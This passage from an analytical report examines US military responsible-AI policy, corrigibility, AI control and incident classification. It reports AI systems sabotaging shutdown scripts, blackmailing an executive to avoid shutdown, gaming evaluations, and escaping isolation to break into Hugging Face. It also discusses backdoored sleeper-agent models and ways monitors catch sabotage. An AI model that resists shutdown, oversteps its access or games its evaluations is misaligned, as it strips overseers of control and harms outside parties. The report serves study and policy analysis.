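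NIST differs most from the defence bodies. It defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A drone that misses a launcher has not endangered any of these, so NIST would count the miss as a lack of reliability. NIST also warns that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict. For example, a simpler recogniser might be easier to explain but less accurate.

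### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. In 2004 the American human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See gave a widely used definition of trust as the belief that an agent will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. The Pentagon can raise trust with a training course or a better screen without changing the system, and it can improve a system that its users still ignore.

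People can trust automated systems too much or too little, and both mistakes have contributed to deaths. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. On Guam, by contrast, American aviation officials had largely disabled a system that warned controllers about low-flying aircraft, because it gave too many false alarms. In 1997 a Korean Air jumbo jet flew into a hill there and 228 people died.

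Suppose an analyst reviews the drone's photographs, a fifth of which show fog. The recogniser is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog. The analyst working alone is right 80 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent in fog.

| How the analyst uses the recogniser | Correct overall |
| --- | --- |
| Never follows it | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78% |
| Always follows it | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% |
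| Follows it only in clear weather | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% |

A commander who simply told analysts to trust the machine would raise their accuracy by four percentage points in this example. If half the photographs showed fog, the same order would lower it by five points, because the analysts would be right 75 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with the recogniser. Calibrated trust, which means relying on the system where its accuracy warrants it, helps in both cases.

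Defence officials probably worry more than civilian regulators do about users trusting AI too little, because a weapon that troops won't use has no military value. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that adoption in the department was still under 50 per cent. Distrust may not be the reason, since some staff may have no use for the tools.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

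DARPA's main attempt to calibrate users' trust in AI by technical means was its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme funded 11 teams to build systems that could explain their outputs, and another group to study the psychology of explanation. It aimed to help users understand these systems, trust them appropriately and manage them well.

RISE maps which parts of an image a recogniser relies on, without needing access to the model's weights. It covers random parts of a photograph, runs the recogniser, and repeats this thousands of times. Each pixel's importance is the recogniser's average score over the runs that left the pixel visible. If the "launcher" score averages 0.8 when the launch tube is visible and 0.5 when only the road beside it is, the map highlights the tube. If the road gets the higher score, the recogniser has probably learned to associate launchers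 with roads, which gives the analyst a reason to doubt it when it labels a lorry on a road as a launcher.

For systems that plan, a team at Oregon State University worked on reward decomposition. A planner trained by reinforcement learning estimates the total future reward Q from taking action a in situation s. The team split that total into its sources:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose the drone can fly over a lorry park or a forest. The planner scores the lorry park at 8 (9 points for expected detections minus 1 for fuel) and the forest at 2 (3 minus 1). An operator who saw this breakdown might ask why a lorry park should contain nine launchers, and so discover the fault in the scoring rule, whereas the totals alone would not prompt that question.

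The Oregon State team tested such displays on 124 people who watched an AI play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the sources of reward, some saw maps of what the AI was attending to, some saw both and some saw neither. Only those who saw both understood the AI significantly better than those who saw neither. But they also found the explanations much more tiring, and in some situations they were worse than everyone else at predicting the AI's next move.

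David Gunning, who started the programme, and three colleagues reviewed it in 2021. Its user studies had involved about 12,700 people, most of them unsupervised participants online. They reported that:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter.
- The effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse.
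- Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and in unusual cases.
- Letting users advise the system raised their trust well above what explanations achieved.

Calibration depends on the fourth finding, which has not held everywhere. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and explanations were no better than showing how confident the AI was. Users' preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations make users safer.

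An explanation can also be wrong about the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some popular methods for highlighting important pixels still produced almost the same pictures, which an analyst would have found just as convincing.

### What "governable" assumes about the system

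The Pentagon's principle that AI should be "governable" is close to what alignment researchers call corrigibility. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason not to. A corrigible system lets people shut it down, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and helps keep its safety measures working. Both ideas assume that designers will make mistakes, but the Pentagon's principle is about what operators can do to a system, while corrigibility is about how the system responds.

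Switching off the drone takes three steps. Someone has to notice the problem in time, the order has to reach the drone, and the drone has to stop. Suppose operators notice half of all dangerous departures in time, the order then gets through nine times in ten, and the drone then stops 99 times in a hundred. Operators would stop 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 45 per cent, of the departures. A drone that always stopped when ordered would barely change that figure, but noticing nine in ten departures in time would raise it to 80 per cent.

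Some steps in stopping a drone need more cooperation from its planner than others. A separate circuit can cut the motors without the planner's cooperation, though the drone then falls on whatever is below. A shutdown order that passes through the planner's own software needs some cooperation. Noticing the problem usually needs the most, because headquarters learns about the border region mainly from reports the planner selects. If the planner inflates those reports, headquarters may not think to use the off switch, even if it works.

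The principle's wording adds to the difficulty because, read literally, it requires the AI capability itself to detect unintended consequences. A planner with misaligned goals would be unreliable at identifying them. The department could instead meet the principle with an independent monitor, like the one that turns the drone back from the border, but only for behaviour that a simple program can recognise.

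There is a mathematical argument about when a system would want to keep its off switch working. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley set it out in 2017 as the off-switch game. Let U be the value of a flight to headquarters. The planner doesn't know U, but thinks it is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. It has three options:

- Carry on and disable the switch: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4.
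- Shut itself down: 0.
- Leave the switch alone and let an operator who knows U decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = +8.

A planner that maximizes U leaves the switch alone, because the operator will stop only the bad flights. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, the third option is worth 8 − 12e, which is still best if e is below a third. But if the planner treats the flight as certain to be worth +10, the switch can only lower its score. The drone's planner has a fixed scoring rule and assigns no uncertainty to it, so that rule gives it no reason to accept correction.

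An AI planner that never encountered an off switch in training has no reason to take one into account, so it wouldn't necessarily resist being switched off. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that the training method matters too. If operators keep interrupting a learning system, some algorithms learn to avoid the interruptions, while others ignore them or need only a small change to do so. An army that retrains its planner on flights its operators cut short would need to know whether the algorithm learns to avoid interruptions.

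A language model can interfere with its own shutdown, at least in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of arithmetic problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the sabotage disappeared once they told the model that shutdown took priority over the task. Even on that reading, shutdown depended on well-worded instructions.

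### What the auditors found in October 2026

*Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress's auditor, GAO, published on 14 October 2026, examines how far the Pentagon has carried out its own programme. CDAO's records from April 2026 listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete, almost four years after the department set them. One of the first it completed required each part of the department to appoint someone to lead the other lines of effort.

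A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. In February 2026 three were filled, and officials thought the rest were unlikely to be filled during a reorganisation. According to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief, the division built the department's Responsible AI toolkit, issued its policy on generative AI and leads its red teaming of frontier models. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, although the services and agencies do most of the work on their own systems.

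The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the staff were busy with other work, which Military Times describes as guidance on generative AI and on managing AI risks across the government. During those months, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

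GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper's summary of the report, describes several of them. The army wants sensors on a new fighting vehicle to spot enemy drones, the navy is putting target recognition on uncrewed boats, and the Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they can't reach their commanders. The fullest count of the answers is in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

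| Subject | Answers from the ten |
| --- | --- |
| Governance tenet | All had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring once deployed | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Requirements that match the tenets | Four said there were none |

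The last two rows matter most for whether a system is "governable". Operators can't switch off a drone for behaviour that nobody is monitoring, and a contractor has little reason to build in monitoring that the written requirements omit. The row on risks is harder to interpret, because the six projects that found risks may be safer than the four that found none if the six looked harder.

The ten projects are a small share of at least 378, and GAO cautions against generalising from them. The officials were describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage. They answered between June and August 2025, when the council was barely functioning. Their answers also predate the department's new AI strategy of January 2026, so they don't show its effects.

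Two of the obstacles they mentioned are practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the Marine Corps complained that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models. Without that information, even willing staff can hardly make a model traceable.

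The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) covers similar topics, including governance, risk management and training. But the ministry was reporting on itself, so its account is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

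### A constraint or a help to adoption

The Pentagon has been open about wanting Responsible AI to speed adoption. GAO quotes the 2022 plan's reasoning that trust overcomes hesitancy and so gets AI into use sooner. Officials said the Responsible AI Division's task was to build trust through rigorous assessment and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. Hicks's memo, quoted in CNAS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), called for an AI ecosystem that "builds confidence with end-users". The department also uses this vocabulary in recruitment. CDAO's *A Crash Course for the Warfighter on Responsible AI* asks troops with friends at Google or an AI start-up to tell them how much the department cares about developing AI the right way, and to encourage them to work with the department.

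One reason to think the words also constrain the department is that its directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons' AI to be consistent with the five principles. Elsewhere the 2021 tenets have less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that they are "a memo", not a department instruction. Even so, nine of the ten projects had at least begun to set up oversight, and without the 64 lines of effort GAO would have had much less to measure the department against.

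Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". He is surely right about a recogniser that fails in fog, which would be both irresponsible to deploy and ineffective. He is less clearly right when an honest assessment would lower troops' trust in a system that their commanders want in service next month. A division whose job is both to assess AI and to speed its adoption then has to choose between the two. The best evidence that the principles constrain the department would be a project it stopped or redesigned for breaking one of them, but public examples are hard to find.

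The seven empty posts fit neither view well. If the department took the principles as a limit, it would want people to enforce them, and if it only wanted to win users over, it would still need people to write the guidance and run the training. The vacancies suggest that Responsible AI was a low priority in 2026. Its meaning was also changing. The department adopted the term to restrain itself, but under the January strategy it also uses the term to restrain its suppliers, because Responsible AI now includes using models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

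## Enemy, misuser, accident or the system itself as the source of danger

The Pentagon's rule about switching off a misbehaving AI system applies whatever the cause, but many other decisions depend on what officials think the cause is. They call in cybersecurity or counter-intelligence staff if they think an enemy tampered with the system, and engineers if they think it malfunctioned. Their view of the cause also affects which research they find useful.

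### Four sources of danger

| Source | Who or what originates the harm | Example | What it asks of research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy | Someone who attacks the system | A supplier plants the yellow-square trigger | Robust models, secure supply chains, ways to find tampering |
| Misuser | Someone who turns a working system to a bad purpose | An officer uses the drone to follow his former wife | Tests of what a system enables people to do, safeguards, control of access |
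| Accident | Nobody; the system or its operators make a mistake | The recogniser mistakes a lorry for a launcher in fog | Better data, wider testing, backups |
| The system itself | A system that competently pursues a goal nobody intended | The planner follows its orders only in trials | Ways to shape and check goals, and to contain systems that have the wrong ones |

An enemy works against the system's operator, while a misuser is often the operator. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about misusers. It had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies and other organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Those agents did what the attackers wanted, so making them more reliable would only have helped the attackers.

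It's harder to separate an accident from a system with a goal of its own. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the system became more capable. A better recogniser would make fewer mistakes in fog, but a better planner with the wrong goal would find more ways to pursue it. The four sources of danger also leave out structural risks, in which many people and systems interact badly although no single one is at fault. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes these as a separate category.

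American agencies have often used fewer categories. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, presented its 2021 scheme that divides AI failures into intentional ones, such as trojans and poisoned data, and unintentional ones, such as user error and "unauthorized decisions". NIST's plans for updating its main incident response guide also had two parts, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also planned a separate document on highly capable agents that act outside their task, which would give American incident guidance a place for the fourth source, the system itself.

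### What securitisation theory predicts

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered a theory of what people achieve by calling something a security threat in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call the process securitisation. It works in three steps:

1. A speaker, usually a political leader or official, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state.
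2. The speaker argues that the threat justifies measures outside normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or limits on rights.
3. An audience, such as parliament or the public, accepts the argument.

If the audience rejects the argument, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. The theory doesn't settle whether the threat is real. A government can securitise an imaginary threat or leave a real one to ordinary politics. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally prefer ordinary politics, because people can still argue there about costs and rights.

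Applied to AI, the theory predicts that security officials will gain influence over policy and that more of the work will become secret or urgent. Harms that are hard to present as threats to survival, such as bias in hiring software, will probably get less attention.

Under the theory, governments could still treat AI systems with goals of their own as a security threat, because a threat to survival needn't involve an enemy. The 1998 book, for example, has a chapter on the environment. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including some alignment researchers, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was an attempt at securitisation. Mission framing, by contrast, predicts that agencies will be slow to count AI systems with their own goals as a danger until those systems stop them from doing their jobs.

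Other security scholars think the theory pays too much attention to speeches. Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, argues that security professionals change policy mainly through routine work such as sharing data and managing risk. If he is right, the name of a government institute matters less than what its staff test and with whom.

### Two institutes that dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), on 14 February. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives the center's new remit in full.

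| | United Kingdom | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remit before | Dangerous capabilities, effects on society, system safety and security, loss of human control | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as a focus | Public safety and individual rights as named concerns |
| Stayed | Tests of advanced models; research on loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks |
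| Added or made prominent | A team on criminal misuse with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists | Assessments of adversaries' systems; resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation |

Kyle said that the work of the British institute, AISI, would not change, and this was largely true of its work on alignment. AISI still studies whether models might escape human control, and it has since funded outside research on alignment. But it did lose work on bias and free speech, as securitisation theory would suggest.

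In the United States the turn towards security began before the institute was renamed. In November 2024 it set up a group with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to test AI for risks to national security. The new remit narrowed the centre's focus further, to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is not exhaustive, but a hidden goal in an AI system is hard to demonstrate before it causes harm. The remit mentions "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' systems.

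Lutnick's statement doesn't fit the theory neatly. He claimed that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also promised to keep AI secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a move from safety to secure innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the focus on security vulnerabilities and on testing both American and foreign models, and wanted Congress to give the centre enough money and authority.

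Neither institute gained emergency powers when it was renamed in 2025, and the American centre still depended on voluntary agreements. By the strict standard of the 1998 book, the renamings were at most an attempt at securitisation. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, with its classified threshold for cyber capability, comes closer to what the theory describes. So do the secret safety measures that the White House and AI companies were preparing in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

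The American centre changed its name again after an executive order in September 2026 told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers the same technologies US law calls artificial intelligence. The current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six duties in almost the same words Lutnick's department used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

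CAISSI's published work mostly follows that list:

- Chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI, the company that developed it with the centre, tried it on about 30 models. They averaged about 50 per cent accuracy, and the best reached about 67. Even when the models recognised that a question might be dangerous, they usually answered it. The government chose chemistry as the subject.
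- Chinese models. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai.
- American models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release.

DualChem tests for misuse, and the Chinese evaluations are partly about enemies. But the centre's researchers have also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem that can arise without a misuser or an enemy.

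A consortium of companies and universities that advises NIST changed in a similar way, dropping "Safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* listed six working groups that month. One still covered bias in generative tools, but none was specifically about agents escaping control. By October the consortium had a group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment.

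### The same hidden behaviour, planted or learned

Suppose two drones have planners with identical weights. Each planner follows its orders when the drone carries test equipment, but otherwise avoids dangerous areas and reports them as empty. In the first drone, a foreign agent who worked for the supplier planted this behaviour. In the second, it came from ordinary training, because engineers penalised the planner for avoiding danger, but only on flights with test equipment.

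No test of the planners can tell them apart, since they are identical. Investigators would have to look at training records and at the people who had access to them. In practice they would have one suspicious planner and would have to estimate how it got that way. Suppose they believe that hidden behaviour arises by itself 20 times as often as enemies plant it. They then find that the trigger is something arbitrary, such as a yellow square, and they expect an arbitrary trigger in 90 per cent of planted cases but only 5 per cent of the others. The odds that someone planted it are

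(1/20) × (0.90/0.05) = 0.9, which is a probability of about 47 per cent.

So even quite suspicious evidence doesn't settle whether an enemy was responsible. And an enemy who wanted to avoid blame would choose a trigger that looked like a natural result of poor training, such as the presence of test equipment.

Official guidance now classifies incidents partly by the source of the danger. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "SI control incident". An agent causes one if it takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it, and the guidance treats behaviour from a deliberately planted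 backdoor as instructed. The second drone's behaviour could therefore count as a control incident, while the same behaviour in the first drone would not.

The distinction matters in practice because the cause determines what else needs checking. If a foreign agent planted the behaviour, the army should check everything else that came from the supplier. If ordinary training produced it, the developer should check every model it trained in the same way. But responders may not know the cause when they have to act. An expert at a security company makes this objection in an article the company sponsored, which the Lebanese news site Lebanon24 summarises. He argues that during an incident, investigators can usually see whose credentials an AI agent used and what it did, but not why. His company sells products for managing such credentials, but the objection is sound regardless. The army would ground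 both drones first and could work out the cause afterwards.

In research, the study of planted behaviour and the study of behaviour that nobody planted overlap more than the official definitions do. Alignment researchers have deliberately planted behaviour in models, as people who test Trojan detectors do, but to learn about behaviour that nobody planted. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden flaws when they gave it as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, which showed that such training can fail to remove a hidden policy. The experiment did not show that ordinary training would produce such a policy or make it equally persistent.

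### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and no human attacker directed them.

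METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal its answers. MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Lebanon24, said they were looking for solutions to problems they couldn't solve, and reported that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behaviour. The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for from Hugging Face, but both connect it to the agents' efforts to handle the evaluation.

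People could reasonably describe this as hacking, failed containment or misaligned goals. Removing one cause at a time makes the difference clearer:

| If this had been different | Effect on the break-in | What would have remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face had no weakness the agents could use | It would have failed | Agents on the internet, free to try other targets |
| OpenAI's isolation had held | It would not have reached Hugging Face | Agents ready to break in if they got the chance |
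| Training had not rewarded such behaviour | The agents would probably not have tried | Weak isolation and a vulnerable company |

To Hugging Face's security staff, it was hacking because intruders had entered their systems without permission. The word is less useful for assigning blame, because the main American computer-crime law applies to people who intentionally gain unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do so. Anthropic and Microsoft had already raised a related problem. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

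Failed containment is the easiest of the three descriptions to establish, since the agents were not supposed to reach the internet. But it doesn't explain why they then broke into another company, which a recogniser that got out of its test environment would not have done.

The case for misaligned goals is good but incomplete. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do, while the agents apparently pursued something closer to a high score. This resembles the planner that inflated its reports, except that the agents harmed a company with no part in the test. Google DeepMind's narrower definition of misalignment would also require the agents to have known that they were acting against OpenAI's intent. Their use of an unauthorised board suggests that they knew this but doesn't prove it. An explanation based on goals also has to account for the roughly 500 agents that didn't join in, though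 some may never have had the opportunity.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that, in Anthropic's incidents of the same period, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the company's test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for a practice target may still have the goal its developers intended.

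The October practices don't require choosing between these descriptions. In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An investigator has to establish what the AI system did and whether anyone told it to, but not what goals, if any, it had. The definition is therefore usable while scientists still disagree about whether AI systems have goals.

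Some of the advice goes well beyond ordinary cybersecurity. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, check similar agents for involvement, and verify key facts with people and with models from a different family. If an incident happens during training, they should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. With the last point, the NSA has now endorsed alignment researchers' long-standing concern that punishing a system whenever it gets caught may teach it to avoid detection.

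The break-in may have hastened this advice, but official interest began earlier. In April 2026 the NSA and agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand had published guidance on AI agents in critical infrastructure and defence. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) gives "behavior risks" as one of the guidance's five categories. This counts somewhat against the mission explanation, because the agencies listed the problem before an incident as serious as Hugging Face. Supporters of the explanation could reply that an agent misbehaving in a power station clearly threatens the agencies' missions.

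The October practices do little for outside victims. The head of a security company, writing in TechRadar, counted about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party. The practices tell developers to notify outside parties, but they are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and Hugging Face was not doing either when the agents reached it.

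### Treating an AI system as an insider

An insider threat is the danger that someone with authorised access will use it to harm their organisation. The US government ordered its agencies to set up insider-threat programmes in 2011, after an army analyst, Chelsea Manning, gave classified documents to WikiLeaks. The idea is familiar to security officials, and it suits AI agents because an agent with access to email and databases doesn't have to break in.

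Alignment researchers have developed their own version, which they call AI control. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, described it in 2023. They assume a capable model might be trying to subvert its developers' safety measures, and ask whether those measures would still work. One method uses a weaker but more trusted model to decide which of the capable model's actions people should check.

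Suppose agents at headquarters take 10,000 actions a week and staff can check 200. If staff choose at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of catching any one act of sabotage. Suppose that chance rises to 60 per cent if the trusted model chooses the 200 most suspicious actions instead. An agent that needs to sabotage five things without getting caught would succeed with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent, under random checks, and 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, with the trusted model.

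That calculation treats the five acts as independent. If the agent has found a kind of sabotage that the trusted model never detects, it could succeed every time.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) applied the insider comparison to 16 language models from several developers. Each model had access to email in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. In another version, the researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so these figures don't predict how often models would do this in an ordinary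 office. But the difference between 55 and 6.5 per cent suggests that trials can understate the danger when a model believes it is being tested.

The comparison joins the two views best on access, monitoring and evidence. An agency can limit what an AI agent reaches, keep logs that the agent can't alter and require a second person to approve dangerous actions, whether it fears a spy or a misaligned model. CISA updated its advice on human insiders in September 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* summarises what a good programme does. Several parts of it don't transfer well to AI:

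- Assessing individuals. Security staff judge employees partly by their records, finances and relationships. An AI model has none of these, although its developers can examine its training data and internal activity, which no employer can do with a person.
- Early intervention. CISA advises organisations to work with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour. A manager can help an employee with a grievance or debt, and most employees fear prison. It isn't clear what would play the same part for a model.
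- Independence. Vetting 1,200 employees produces 1,200 judgements, and a few mistakes may not matter much. If 1,200 agents run on the same model, one mistaken judgement can apply to all of them.
- Speed. Staff may have weeks to notice an employee copying files, but agents can do the same work in minutes.

Who counts as an insider also depends on whose organisation is at risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were insiders at OpenAI but outsiders to Hugging Face, so a programme that protects OpenAI's secrets would not necessarily have protected anyone else. Such a programme also would not help if an organisation itself gave an agent a harmful task, because the agent would be doing what the organisation wanted.

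An employer mostly has to accept the motives people already have, and insider-threat programmes manage the risk that remains. AI developers help to create a model's motives, if it has any, through the data and rewards they choose. OpenAI could respond to the Hugging Face break-in with stronger isolation and closer monitoring, as it would after a theft by an employee. It could also change the training that its researchers blamed for the break-in, but the insider comparison offers no method for doing that.

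## Reliability as the buyer defines it

A developer that chooses a model's training data and rewards can train it to refuse certain tasks, but an army that buys the model may count every refusal as a fault. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, went to court over this. The dispute began with a contract. Contracts turn a general wish for safe AI into requirements that a supplier has to meet.

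### What a supplier is paid to deliver

Suppose a border brigade complains that it finds missile launchers too late. A requirements office turns the complaint into statements that a tester can check, such as "report 95 per cent of launchers within ten minutes". The programme office puts these into a request for bids to supply drones, and the winner's contract repeats them. When the drones arrive, the army can reject any that don't conform to the contract, but it normally has to accept and pay for those that do.

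Suppose two suppliers can meet every requirement. One bids $10 million. The other bids $11 million because its engineers want to compare how the planner behaves on flights that look like trials and on flights that don't. If the army takes the cheapest acceptable bid, the careful supplier loses. American agencies may pay more for quality, but they have to tell bidders in advance which qualities will count. If the army asks for the comparison after signing the contract, it will probably have to pay extra.

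"The planner shall have no misaligned goals" would be a useless requirement because no inspector could check it. An office could address the problem indirectly by requiring the supplier to hand over training records, report any reward hacking its engineers found, and let government testers examine the model's internal activity. But someone has to think of such requirements first, and four of the ten military AI projects that GAO surveyed had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets.

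### Why refusals and delays count as failures

A developer often measures a model by the share of its answers that are correct, while a military headquarters cares about how many of its requests are answered correctly and on time. If a launcher moves after 20 minutes, a correct report of its location that takes 30 is no more useful to the brigade than a refusal. Suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests. It refuses 25, answers 15 correctly but too late, gets 30 wrong and answers the other 930 correctly and on time. Of the 975 answers it gave, 945 were correct, or about 97 per cent, but headquarters got what it needed for 93 per cent of its requests.

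Even so, a buyer should sometimes prefer a refusal. Let r be the cost of a refusal, w the cost of a wrong answer, and q the chance that the model would answer correctly. Answering costs (1 − q) × w on average, so refusing is cheaper whenever

q < 1 − r/w.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, the model should refuse any task on which it is less than 90 per cent reliable. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. A supplier and an army could therefore agree that a model is right 80 per cent of the time and still disagree about whether it should answer, because they disagree about how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. More testing of the model wouldn't settle that disagreement.

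### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth wrote in a six-page Pentagon memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum was one of three that day that together set an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

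Several of his orders bear directly on what suppliers have to deliver:

- Lawful use. Within 180 days, officials must put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.
- Updates. CDAO must arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a "primary procurement criterion".
- Objectivity. CDAO must set benchmarks within 90 days for whether models answer truthfully without ideological "tuning". This is also a primary criterion.
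- Waivers. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that don't come from statute. Hegseth wanted it to clear obstacles in testing and certification, among other areas.

The waiver power could matter more than the other three. The board can't waive the main rules on operational testing, because Congress wrote them into law. But the five ethical principles, the Responsible AI tenets and the directive on autonomous weapons are department policy, and the memorandum doesn't exempt them from waiver.

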